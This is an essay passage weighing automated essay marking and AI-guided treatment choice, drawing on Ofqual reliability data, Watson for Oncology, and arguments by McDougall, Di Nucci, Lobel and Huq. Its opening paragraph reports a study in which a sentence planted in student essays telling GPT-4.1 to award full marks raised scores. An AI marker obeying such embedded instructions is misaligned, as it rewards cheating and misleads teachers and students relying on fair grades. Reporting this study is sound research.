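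Language models don't use a fixed formula of this kind, so BABEL's success is weak evidence against them. But a student can try to manipulate them by writing instructions into an essay. Karjus and colleagues tested this on 100 essays by Estonian 15- and 16-year-olds, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the marker. When they added a sentence telling the model to award full marks, scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and one essay gained 16. The researchers tried only one model and gave it no protection against the trick, so the figures may not hold for a system built to resist it. They also think a person checking the work would probably notice the instruction.

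Hidden instructions are cheating, and a school can punish them. For teaching, it matters more whether honest students would start to write differently, and another of the Estonian experiments gives some reason to worry. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays, using guidance adapted from the published marking criteria, and then mark them. Nineteen received full marks and the other lost one point. The model's average for real students was 18.2 out of 27, and the two human markers gave full marks only nine times between them across 764 student essays. No person marked the model's essays, so they may have been excellent, or the model may give higher marks to prose like its own. If it does, students could gain marks by imitating a chatbot, as they once could by padding their paragraphs.

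Karjus and colleagues also conclude that the criteria describe features any writer can aim at, which would be true whoever did the marking. Students already write for human examiners, and NCTE complains that high-stakes writing tests narrow what schools teach even without machine marking. So automation may worsen an existing problem more than it creates a new one. Christodoulou thinks that students are far less likely to try to trick the system if they know a person will look at their work, and that trying does harm even when it fails. Schools could test the claim about students' behaviour by telling some classes that a person will check their essays and others that nobody will.

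### Banning AI for students and marking with it

The teacher who wrote to Appiah also objected to what she saw as hypocrisy. Her department had made its 13-year-old students sign a contract not to use AI on an essay, and then some of her colleagues used an AI platform to mark the essays and copied the grades into their records.

Appiah disagrees, because the two uses have different purposes. Students who let AI write their essays lose the practice the assignment is meant to give them, whereas a teacher who gets help with marking loses no such practice and may gain time for things only she can do. But he says the platform must assess the work reliably, and the teacher should review its comments, check that she agrees, and note what to raise in class. The colleagues who copied the grades across don't seem to have met these conditions.

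Appiah's answer deals well with the charge of inconsistency, but the teacher had also said that a student who makes an effort should have her "undivided attention". A teacher can apply consistent rules and still fail to give students that attention. Appiah would presumably say that attention matters because it helps students, so a teacher may give it wherever it helps most. Warner thinks reading the essay is part of what she owes them.

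The charge is harder to answer when teachers keep their use of AI secret. Teachers commonly require students to disclose when they have used AI, and many now use it themselves. In the National Education Union's *State of education* survey of 9,408 members teaching in English state schools, 76% used AI tools for their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, though mostly to create teaching materials. NCTE now calls AI "inescapable" in its *Artificial Intelligence English Language Arts (AI ELA) Framework for ELA Teachers* (2026). According to Education Week (2026), it wants teachers to model ethical use, for example by telling students when they have used AI to create an assignment. It would be odd to disclose the source of a worksheet but not of a grade. Watkins also wants disclosure, and Cunningham reports in *Teachers left guessing after ministry U-turn on AI rules* that Abercrombie says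 students should know when AI marks their work.

### A quiz, an essay and an exam

The four arguments apply very unevenly to different kinds of work, such as a quiz with short, fixed answers, an essay for a teacher's own class, and an exam with some long answers that strangers mark.

| Argument | Weekly quiz | Course essay | National exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking is how a teacher knows a student | Weak: a list of each student's errors tells her most of it. | Strong, if she has time to read properly. | None: the examiner never meets the student. |
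| Marking is how teachers learn standards | Weak: the answer key has settled the standard. | Moderate, and stronger when colleagues compare marks. | Strong, but marking a sample may be enough. |
| A writer deserves a reader | None: the student isn't telling anyone anything. | Strong, especially for a final draft. | Weak: nobody replies to the candidate. |
| Students will write for the machine | Weak: the surest trick is to learn the answers. | Moderate: a teacher who knows the student may notice. | Strong: the stakes are high and a trick that works can spread. |

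A teacher can therefore let software grade a quiz with little loss, as long as she looks at the results. The educational argument for having a teacher grade is most convincing for the course essay, and it is mostly about reading the essay and responding to it rather than choosing the grade.

Almost none of the arguments here support having a student's own teacher mark the national exam, and blind marking deliberately rules that out. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* accepts that machines don't understand irony or allegory, but asks whether this should rule out every use of them in standardised tests. Worries about gaming and professional learning are good reasons to keep people marking some scripts. Requiring a person to mark every script needs a further reason, such as the claim that a candidate should be able to ask someone to defend the mark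 as their own judgement.

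## The argument that treatment should be chosen by patient and clinician

Unlike a student, who has no say in her own mark, a patient can refuse any treatment and choose among those her doctor offers. The objection to letting software choose a treatment therefore starts from the patient's values.

In *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), physicians describe a retired teacher whose AI symptom checker had flagged an abnormal heart rhythm and favoured an invasive procedure. The teacher arrived frightened and convinced that only one course was correct, but mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring, which the evidence also supported, suited those aims better. The physicians say the software lacked the information that decided the case, though they don't accuse it of a medical error.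 They estimate that about a quarter of US healthcare spending depends on decisions of this kind.

### The values inside a ranking

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, developed the argument in *Computer knows best?* by looking at how Watson for Oncology presented its advice. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained the system, which also drew on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. It took details from a patient's medical record and sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, roughly how long patients live without the cancer coming back.

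Ranking treatments requires deciding what makes one better than another. McDougall takes Watson's ranking to be based on the value of living as long as possible, which many patients share. But some people with terminal cancer choose more chemotherapy, while others choose care that keeps them comfortable. McDougall sees two dangers in giving them all the same ranking. It may not reflect a patient's own values, and because the screen doesn't show that the ranking depends on a value at all, the patient and doctor may take the top option for the right answer. McDougall therefore fears a return to paternalism, with "computer knows best" in place of "doctor knows best".

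Watson also gave doctors information about side effects, so a doctor could go through the list with the patient and ask what she thought. McDougall finds this inadequate because the patient would be reacting to a list already ranked by someone else's priorities, and argues that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. This objection depends partly on whether doctors and patients defer to the ranking. If they readily depart from the top option, the order does little harm, and McDougall offers no study showing that Watson's users deferred to it.

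McDougall proposes software that adjusts to each patient's values. As a precedent, she cites a simulation for disputes over urban development, whose designers refused to favour any group's values and let each group compare the plans by what mattered most to it. A medical version could prompt doctor and patient to discuss the patient's goals before it ranked treatments. That might improve on current practice. McDougall cites research finding that few health professionals consistently try to involve patients, and even fewer adjust care to their preferences. She leaves open whether such a system could keep up as a patient's priorities changed during an illness.

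### Di Nucci's objections

Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies with three objections. He says that McDougall confuses AI, by which he means machines that imitate human abilities, with machine learning, which handles more data than any human could. Watson used machine learning, so he thinks calling it AI makes it sound more threatening than it was. But most researchers treat machine learning as a branch of AI, and McDougall's argument doesn't depend on the label, because a printed table that ranked treatments by survival would contain the same value judgement.

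Di Nucci also thinks McDougall underestimates personalised medicine. He argues that software with enough data could take account of each patient's wishes, probably better than an overworked oncologist, and that a general argument about AI shouldn't rest on one version of one company's product. He is right about the product, but software that takes account of each patient's wishes is very close to what McDougall recommends. He also doesn't distinguish between tailoring treatment to a patient's body and tailoring it to the patient's wishes. Data on similar patients can show how a drug is likely to affect a 70-year-old woman with weak kidneys, but someone has to ask her, or guess, whether she would put up with the side effects for an extra year of life.

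His remaining objection is that Watson only gave advice, while the oncologist and patient decided, and that doctors could always sway patients by how they presented the options. This is a better point, because the patient could still say no. But Watson's advice went beyond evidence, such as a 60% survival rate for an operation, because a green label is a judgement about whether the operation is worth having. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020), in *Ethics of medical AI*, later described a continuum of ways to use Watson, from giving it very little influence to full control over what the doctor recommends. They added that only better recommendations, not savings, could justify full control.

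Di Nucci and colleagues also examine IBM's claim that Watson usually agreed with oncologists. In two early studies, the researchers counted a case as agreement if the oncologists' choice appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber lists. Even a much stricter test of agreement with doctors would have left out what the patients wanted.

Di Nucci ended his original reply with a worry nearly opposite to McDougall's. He worried that if software included the patient's values in its calculation, its advice might become opaque and no longer purely medical, so doctor and patient could not responsibly rely on it. This fits badly with his claim that such software is well placed to include those values, but the worry is reasonable. A patient who sees only the final ranking can't tell whether an option came second because it works less well or because the software predicted she would dislike it. Developers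 could avoid the problem by showing the likely outcomes separately from the values and letting her change the values to see how the ranking changes.

McDougall (2019), in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replied that she had never predicted a catastrophe and that she saw opportunities as well as risks. The two disagree less than the exchange suggests, since both want the patient involved in the decision and think software could help.

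### Speech against survival

An invented example shows how much a hidden value can matter. A patient has cancer of the larynx (voice box). Surgery gives her a 60% chance of survival, but she will lose her speech. Radiotherapy gives her a 40% chance, and she will keep her speech. Survival with speech counts as 1, death as 0, and survival without speech as *v*, the value she puts on it. Multiplying each chance of survival by the value of that outcome gives 0.60 × *v* for surgery and 0.40 × 1 for radiotherapy.

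| Value of life without speech (*v*) | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Surgery |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.40 | Surgery |
| 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Radiotherapy |

The two treatments have equal value when 0.60 × *v* equals 0.40, which is when *v* is about 0.67. Two patients with the same tumour and the same odds should therefore have different treatments if one values life without speech at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. Ranking treatments by survival alone, as some software does, applies the top row to every patient, which amounts to assuming that no patient minds losing her speech.

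The turning point also depends on the medical facts. If better radiotherapy raised survival to 50%, the turning point would rise to about 0.83, and a patient at 0.8 who had been right to choose surgery would now do better with radiotherapy. The arithmetic is simple once the odds and the value are known, but it is hard to find out what value a patient places on life without speech. Researchers often use the time trade-off, which asks how many years with speech would be as good as ten years without it. An answer of nine years gives a value of 0.9.

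People differ on this choice. In *Speech and survival*, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 business executives. Radiotherapy at the time preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30 to 40% of patients survived three years, fewer than after surgery. From the volunteers' answers, the researchers calculated that about 20% would choose radiotherapy to keep their voices. A ranking of treatments by survival would have suited the other 80%, which helps explain why the value judgment built into it is so easy to overlook.

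In *Speech and Survival*, a letter to the same journal, Wise, Fried and colleagues objected that none of the volunteers had the disease. Later research supports their caution. *Could Primary Chemoradiotherapy in T2 Glottic Cancers Yield Results Comparable to Primary Radiotherapy in T1?* summarises a review of 20 studies of patients with head and neck cancers. In every study, patients put cure and survival first. They were also more willing than people without cancer to endure harsh treatment for a chance of living longer.

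Patients who lose the larynx no longer have to lose all speech. *Chemoradiotherapy but Not Radiotherapy Alone for Larynx Preservation in T3* reports average values of 0.64 for life after treatment that preserves the larynx and 0.56 for life after its removal, when each goes well. When they go badly, the values are almost identical, at 0.33 and 0.32. The ratio of 0.56 to 0.64 is about 0.88, so a patient with these average values would choose surgery in the invented example, but an average can't show what a particular patient wants.

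Clinicians don't necessarily know what their patients would choose. In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 20% of patients said they would give up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, while 46% of health professionals thought their patients would. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts patients and the other counts professionals with an opinion about patients. Still, they suggest that a doctor who guesses a patient's preference could recommend too little surgery, just as software that considers only survival could recommend too much.

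Another problem is that letting patients set the values, as McDougall proposes, doesn't help much if the software's designers have chosen the wrong list of outcomes. *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer* describes a study in which patients chose between packages of outcomes, so that researchers could work out how much each outcome mattered. Patients cared most about being able to swallow, closely followed by how long they would live, and much less about their voice. Software that adjusted perfectly to a patient's views on only speech and survival would have left out swallowing.

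### Must a clinician make the choice?

The physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defend the clinician's part in choosing treatment in an October 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but say that treatment choice has no single correct answer, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Clinical trials tend to cover particular populations, and many real patients have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals that the trials didn't measure. Good doctors therefore often depart from the textbook answer, and someone has to take responsibility for that choice. Parsons and Rodman conclude that the clinician's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty", however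 accurate AI becomes.

In NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, Parsons uses two patients to illustrate that there is no single answer to how a disease should be treated. Marcus and Tomás are both 68 and have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. They can have surgery or radiation now, risking incontinence and sexual problems, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. Fewer than 3 in 100 such men die of the cancer within 15 years whichever they choose, though it spreads about twice as often with monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure, which is more likely to kill him, and he has seen radiation leave a friend diminished. His doctor recommends monitoring, and he is relieved.

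The example shows that whoever recommends a treatment must know a good deal about the patient, but not that only a doctor can. Tomás's heart failure would be in his medical record, and he could tell a chatbot about his friend. The doctors in the Los Angeles Times say that AI cannot address the question of what matters most to a patient, but their story about the teacher shows only that one symptom checker didn't include that question. A doctor who has just met the patient has to ask it too. A better reason for wanting a doctor is that many patients don't have an answer ready. When one of the authors asked a friend who was unsure whether to have surgery, the friend paused for a long time. Helping someone work out what she wants is harder than recording what she says, though it would take experiments to find out whether people do it better than software.

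The case for a clinician therefore rests mainly on accountability. A hospital could answer for its software by compensating patients and correcting faults, as the earlier discussion of the responsibility gap suggested. Parsons and Rodman ask for more, saying that a clinician truly owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome.

A doctor who is required to reason about treatment can't just sign whatever appears on the screen, but she doesn't have to come up with the plan herself. Senior doctors regularly approve plans that junior colleagues have drawn up, and they can answer for those plans if they understood the case and could have refused. If that is enough, software could propose the treatment for a doctor to approve.

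Parsons and Rodman argue that clinicians weigh the options differently from a system with nothing at stake, because they will have to answer for the result and expect to see the patient again. That is plausible, though a stake can also distort judgement, as it may for a surgeon paid per operation. And if having a stake qualifies someone to choose, the patient is the best qualified, because she has to live with the result.

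So the argument shows that someone must answer for the treatment, and gives good reason to want that person to understand the case and be able to change the plan. It doesn't show that a clinician must make the choice. It also matters less when there is hardly any risk, as when a patient with a mild rash chooses between two similar creams. The American College of Physicians allows some room for such cases in its September 2026 position paper. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the College says that AI should rarely act autonomously, and then only in simple, low-risk decisions where a clinician can still step in. The American Medical Association puts physicians in charge of fitting decisions to patients' goals, but it also says in its new framework, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, that the aim is "not to preserve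 every task physicians perform today".

### Recommendations that nobody can explain

The philosopher Berman Chan argued in 2023 that doctors should generally not rely on a system if even its developers can't say why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient, even if its recommendations are reliable. He says a doctor must be able to explain what she recommends in order to treat patients effectively and with respect for their dignity and autonomy. A patient can't weigh her options properly without understanding why they are offered. She is also more likely to persist with an unpleasant treatment if her doctor can tell her why it is worth it.

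Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use the system as a writer uses a spellchecker, accepting its suggestion once she can see for herself that it is right. She may also use it, with the patient's informed consent, when the patient is so ill that there is little to lose. The second exception is odd because a dying patient may need an explanation more than most patients do. Such a patient may have to choose between one more treatment and a more comfortable death, and that choice depends on her values as much as any decision in medicine.

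Alex John London, another philosopher, had already made the opposing case in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody can yet fully explain why lithium steadies people's moods. If doctors may prescribe these drugs because the evidence shows they work, it seems inconsistent to reject software supported by equally good evidence.

Chan replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium does know why she chose it. She knows who took part in the trials, how many of them improved, and how her patient resembles them. With an opaque system, she wouldn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. She could look up trials of the recommended drug, but if they convinced her, she would be using the system only for a suggestion that she then judged herself. The disagreement is therefore about cases where the system recommends something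 that no trial has tested for the patient's condition.

Chan is right that not knowing how a drug works is different from not knowing why someone chose it. But researchers could test the system by randomly assigning patients to follow its recommendations or their doctors'. If the patients who followed the system did better, a doctor would know roughly as much about it as she does about lithium, including what kind of people it had helped. The College's paper similarly asks physicians to explain what an AI system does and whether it applies to the patient, as they already do with trial findings.

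Even if such a trial showed that the system's advice produced longer lives on average, a patient who might lose her speech would still need to know the likely results of each option and what the system counted as a good result. She can make a sensible choice without learning how the software works internally, but she needs those two pieces of information, and explaining the drug's mechanism wouldn't provide them.

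Language models change the problem because they readily generate reasons for their recommendations. As with marking, those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A doctor can still check them against the published evidence, which Chan would allow, but a fluent explanation could make the doctor less inclined to check.

### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

When a patient is unconscious or has lost the capacity to decide, a relative or other surrogate usually tries to choose as the patient would have. Surrogates often don't know what the patient would have wanted, and they have to decide under great stress. Several bioethicists have proposed a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, which would use a patient's emails, social media posts, health records and other personal data to predict which treatments she would accept. Annoni, in *Should artificial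 intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, says it could predict her preferences more accurately than her family could.

Supporters usually defend the P4 as a way to respect patients' autonomy. Annoni doubts this, because autonomy involves making one's own decisions as well as getting the treatment one would prefer. If a friend correctly guesses how a woman would vote and fills in her ballot, the woman gets the vote she wanted but hasn't voted. He thinks there are better reasons to develop the tool, such as honouring the patient's individual identity and relieving the people who have to decide for the patient.

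A patient could partly meet this objection by agreeing in advance to the use of a P4. Many people already name a relative to decide for them if they lose capacity. Someone who named a P4 instead, knowing how it worked, would have made her own decision, which doctors could respect. Without such agreement, the P4 also raises a serious privacy problem, because it would search messages that she never meant her doctors or family to read. It also could not help newborns, who need surrogates too but have no past wishes to predict.

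A P4 may also be inaccurate, because most of a person's emails date from when she was well, and the research on laryngeal cancer suggests that healthy people and patients weigh survival differently. Researchers could compare a P4's predictions with the choices of seriously ill people who can still speak for themselves, but those who can't may differ.

An error in the prediction matters more when the treatments are close in value. If a P4 estimated the value of life without speech at 0.9 for the patient in the invented example, the estimate could be off by 0.2 and surgery would still be the better choice. If the estimate were 0.7, an error of 0.05 could lead to the wrong treatment. A surrogate would therefore need to know how uncertain the estimate was and how close it was to the value at which the other treatment becomes better.

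## The case for automation: accuracy, consistency, cost and access

Advocates of automation prefer to compare software with the marking and treatment that people actually get. Much of it is hurried and inconsistent, and some people wait so long that they barely get a decision at all. Those who want humans to keep making these decisions mostly describe a teacher who reads closely or a doctor who asks what the patient wants.

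### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl shaped the modern debate in 1954, when he compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, perhaps talks to colleagues, and forms an opinion. In the mechanical or statistical method, someone puts the facts into a fixed procedure, such as an equation that weights each of a patient's risk factors and adds them up.

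Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reported that across 136 studies the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate as the clinical one. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical predictions about human health and behaviour were about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical predictions did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. A later review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, by Aegisdottir (2006), found a 13% advantage for statistical methods in the most rigorous comparisons.

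Experts often did about as well as the equation. But an equation costs almost nothing to use, so an advocate can fairly argue for choosing the cheaper method when the two perform about equally well.

Kuncel (2013) notes that people collect information well but are less good at combining several pieces of it into a final decision. A doctor may be the best person to discover that a patient lives alone and can't inject herself, yet still give that fact too much or too little weight. This difference supports automating the weighing more than automating the whole consultation.

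Treatment choice is partly prediction. In the invented case of the patient with cancer of the larynx, an equation might estimate her chances of survival after surgery and radiotherapy better than her surgeon could, but it couldn't determine how much she values her voice. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely on what is easy to quantify and leave out the rest, which changes the decision. Watson for Oncology's ranking of treatments by survival is an example. Their objection doesn't contradict Meehl's finding about prediction, but it limits how much of a treatment decision the finding covers.

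Meehl's findings apply less well to marking. Researchers can check a prediction about a patient against what happens to her, but a mark for a history essay doesn't predict anything, so they can only compare the software's mark with marks given by people. Meehl's equations were also perfectly consistent, which presumably explains some of their success. Language models are less consistent, so the equations' success doesn't guarantee theirs.

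### How far human markers agree

In 1912 two American researchers, Starch and Elliott, had teachers at many schools mark the same English exam scripts. As Brimi recounts, they received 142 responses and found a "startling" range of marks. Different pass marks didn't explain the range, since the median mark was almost the same among teachers at schools where 70 was a pass as among those at schools where it was 75. According to Meadows and Billington's review of research on marking reliability, Starch and Elliott expected more agreement in mathematics but found even less. They suspected that some teachers had taken marks off for untidy work while others had ignored it.

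Those teachers came from schools with different standards. England's exam boards train their examiners and give them a common mark scheme, so we might expect their marking to be more consistent. The main evidence is *Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 report for Ofqual by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, which used about 16.4 million marking events from the previous summer's exams. Nearly all came from the pre-marked seeds that boards use to check examiners. The report measured how far examiners' marks differed from the agreed ones on each question, and combined these differences to estimate the likely error across a whole qualification. It then calculated how often an error of that size would push a student over a grade boundary, which gives the chance that a student receives the "definitive" grade, the one that the senior examiners' marks would have produced.

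In an earlier study, Ofqual made a similar calculation for single exam papers, and Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* gives averages for three subjects. The table combines the two sets of figures, which aren't strictly comparable because the figure for a whole qualification is usually higher than those for its individual papers.

| Subject | Chance of the definitive grade | Level |
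|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (the highest) | 96% | Whole qualification |
| French | About 95% | Single paper |
| Physics | About 85% | Single paper |
| English literature | Just over 50% | Single paper |
| English language and literature (the lowest) | 52% | Whole qualification |

The more subjects a student takes, the more likely it is that at least one grade is wrong. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* estimates that of every 100 students taking A levels in English language, English literature and history, only about 20 get the definitive grade in all three. We would expect this if the chance in each subject were about 58%, since 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 is roughly 0.2. For maths, further maths and physics, about 81 in 100 students get the definitive grade in all three.

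The other grades are not necessarily wrong. Rhead and colleagues point out that an essay may deserve more than one legitimate mark, but the boards' systems record only one, so the researchers' measure is strict. In every qualification, the chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 95%. The figures also depend on the design of the exam. If an exam fails to spread students out, the grade boundaries sit close together, and a small disagreement between examiners changes more grades. A board could reduce that problem by writing better questions, without any software. Ofqual maintains that marking is generally good and about as consistent as in other countries. But Sherwood, a critic of the grading system, notes that Ofqual has published these figures for 14 subjects only once, in November 2018.

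An English student's grade can depend on who marks her script. Software that always gave the same script the same mark would remove that luck, but it might be consistently wrong, and how accurately current systems mark is a separate question. Exam boards could also reduce the luck by having two people mark every essay, as Estonia does, though they would have to find and pay many more examiners.

Fatigue may add to the inconsistency. In *AI no substitute for human judgement?*, Sarpong (2026), a finance academic at the University of the Free State in South Africa, argues that by about the 40th exam script a marker has begun to rely on mental shortcuts, so the student at the bottom of the pile gets worse feedback. This is plausible, though he infers it from general research on working memory and doesn't report an experiment on marking. He also calls language models "flawless" at comparing facts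 with a marking rubric, which is much too strong. He proposes that the academic stay in charge and edit the machine's comments.

### What refusing a better machine costs

Suppose a clinic's doctors choose the wrong dose for 5 patients in every 100, and software would do so for 3. Among 10,000 patients, keeping the doctors in charge means 200 more wrong doses. Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks these extra errors should count as harm, though people seldom see them that way because the clinic has only carried on as before. In *Automation Rights* (2024), she proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances, she would have the law ban human intervention altogether.

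Her case can be set out as follows:

1. If an institution could use either of two methods, and one causes fewer serious mistakes, choosing the other harms people.
2. An institution should not harm people in this way without a good enough reason.
3. For some marking and treatment decisions, software makes fewer serious mistakes than the people who would otherwise decide.
4. A general preference for human decisions is not a good enough reason.
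5. Therefore institutions should let software make those decisions.

Lobel complains that critics list the machine's faults without comparing them with people's. She wants lawmakers to compare the two on performance, access, how well anyone can explain the decision, how easily failures can be detected, prospects for improvement, and legal liability. Her best precedent is aviation, where the rules require automation in some riskier conditions. To fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, aircraft must have sufficiently accurate instruments and use autopilot instead of manual control.

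The first premise assumes that people can agree on what counts as a mistake. They can with an aircraft's altitude or a dangerous dose, but often can't with an essay or a choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one. Lobel's medical examples are mostly about diagnosing skin cancer, breast cancer and eye disease, so they give little support to the third premise as it applies to treatment choices.

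Switching to the software could also change who is harmed, because the 300 patients it would fail may not be among the 500 the doctors would fail. In the extreme case, switching harms 300 people who would have been fine and spares 500 others. Health systems accept similar exchanges when they replace one drug with a better one, so this doesn't defeat the argument for switching, but someone harmed by the switch can't simply be told that it made her safer.

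Solove and Matsumi reject the argument that human failings justify automation. Evidence that people judge badly doesn't show that a machine would judge well, and an institution may have other options, such as training its staff or giving them more time. Lobel could accept this, since she asks only for a fair comparison, but that comparison has to include improved human decisions as well as current ones.

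Defenders of human judgement will resist the fourth premise. A general preference for people does look like a poor reason to give 200 patients the wrong dose. But a patient who understands the odds and still wants a doctor to decide is accepting a risk to herself, as patients are allowed to do when they refuse an operation. A ban on human decisions would take away that freedom, while Lobel's right to demand automation would not. Students in a public exam have no equivalent freedom, because a board that let each of them choose a marker couldn't easily claim to hold them all to one standard.

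### A right to a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) tests four possible justifications for a general right to a human decision and works out what might replace it. People might want such a right because humans are more accurate, because they want to take part and hear reasons, because machines don't reason properly or treat people as individuals, or because automation harms society more widely. Huq finds that none of these justifies a general right. To the demand for reasons, for example, he replies that a machine's designers supplied them in advance when they chose its aims and data, and that human officials often give none.

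Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a system is well calibrated if events it gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Huq's broader meaning also covers fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment. A person with this right could complain that the system that judged her was badly designed or unfair to people like her, but she would have no automatic claim to have a human review her case.

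In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq makes a good argument that individual appeals against grades could make the results less fair overall, even if each appeal seemed reasonable. His example is from 2020, when the pandemic cancelled exams and students received data-driven estimates instead. Wealthier families are better placed to challenge a disappointing grade, and some will win increases they don't deserve. He would rather have a regulator or ombudsman audit the whole system.

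Individual challenges can do little about unreliable marking in England's ordinary exams. Tes (2025) reports that students challenged 4.6% of grades that year, while HEPI says about a quarter of grades differ from the definitive grade. The two figures measure different things, but most students who were unlucky with their examiner evidently never ask for a review. Auditing marking software would protect these students whether or not they complained. An auditor could give the software thousands of scripts with agreed marks, check how often it went wrong, and see whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups of students.

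Huq's proposal is narrower than his title suggests. It concerns American government decisions, so it is closer to a public exam than to a private clinic. He thinks machines suit decisions that officials make in large numbers and that have plenty of past data to learn from. He would not use them where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision involves "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". A choice between longer survival and keeping one's voice surely involves such a judgment, and it isn't obvious what an essay mark is supposed to predict. His right to a well-calibrated machine therefore fits a calculation of stroke risk better than it fits treatment choices or essay marking, the decisions people argue about most.

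The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq as arguing for a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. On this view, examiners and doctors should keep making these decisions if they do better than software under the same audit.

### One error, repeated in every case

A fault in a national marking system affects every student's script, not just those marked by one careless examiner. Ofqual's method of calculation helps explain why this matters. Rhead and colleagues assume that errors on different questions are unrelated, because exam boards mostly send a student's answers to examiners question by question. Some errors are too generous and others too harsh, so they partly cancel out.

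Suppose a qualification consists of 16 answers worth 10 marks each, and examiners' typical error on an answer is 1 mark. If the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the total is √16 × 1, or 4 marks out of 160. Now suppose one program marks every answer and gives a student 1 mark too few each time because it undervalues her plain style. The errors are all in the same direction, so she loses 16 marks. The program is as accurate as the examiners on each answer, but its error in her total is four times as large.

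If a grading program were equally harsh to everyone, the exam board could compensate by lowering the grade boundaries, but that wouldn't fix an error that affects only students who write in a certain way. Marking the work again with the same program wouldn't help either, because it would probably repeat the error. In medicine, a system that recommended too much of a drug for people with weak kidneys could do so in every hospital that used it.

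MiDAS, a computer system that Michigan used to handle unemployment claims, made errors on this scale. In the Psyche essay, Huq reports that it labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and that about 85% of those labels, roughly 34,000, were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were false. That rate is still terrible, but it counts against any general rule that human involvement makes decisions worse. The state's income from penalties rose from $3 million to $69 million, so it had little financial reason to look for the fault.

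Advocates reply that a repeated error is easier to correct. Caputo notes that once someone finds a fault in an algorithm, it may be possible to fix it in a way that would not work with a person. Retraining thousands of examiners who each undervalue plain writing would take years, if it worked at all. But this advantage depends on somebody noticing the error, and a student marked down by 16 has no reason to suspect that others have been too. A board that used software for all its marking would still need people to mark a regular sample independently, and would need to check the results for patterns as well as averages.

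### Late feedback, or no doctor

Many advocates care more about access than accuracy. A teacher with a marking load like Warner's has little chance of giving every student careful, prompt comments. A student may learn more from adequate comments while she is still writing than from excellent comments a month later.

Whether software saves teachers' time depends on what they do with its output. Wensleydale School in Yorkshire has tried using AI to mark the longer answers in its mock exams. Its headteacher hopes for faster, more detailed feedback and less bias from teachers who know their students. But according to EdExec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*, workload rose during the trial because staff also marked the papers themselves. Each long answer cost about 45p to process.

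The savings depend heavily on how much checking teachers do, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 150 students each write six long answers, which the software marks for £405 and a teacher would mark in 75 hours, at five minutes per answer. If the software replaces the teacher's marking completely, the school pays only £5.40 for each hour saved. If teachers spend four minutes checking each mark, the school saves only 15 hours and pays £27 for each. Careful checking therefore takes up 60 of the 75 hours the software could save, and a school that checks carelessly has little protection against wrong marks.

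Williamson raises the same difficulty for national exams, where human review could cancel the efficiency gains, and she says the benefits still need testing in each qualification. Sarpong, who favours AI marking, concedes that it might not save much time. The more hopeful figures come from people closer to the products. The time saved by Markly, the Singaporean tool, is one teacher's estimate, and No More Marking's figures are for a system it sells. These claims may well be true, but they are not independent measurements.

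In medicine, the alternative to automation can be much worse than a delay. The World Health Organization projects a shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Software can't do most of these workers' tasks, such as delivering babies or setting bones, but it might take over some routine treatment decisions. Utah is already piloting automated prescription renewals.

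In a hypothetical district, 1,000 patients have the same illness, but doctors can see only 400 of them. The recovery rate is 50% without treatment, 70% when software chooses the treatment, and 85% when a doctor does.

| Arrangement | See a doctor | Use software | Get no care | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
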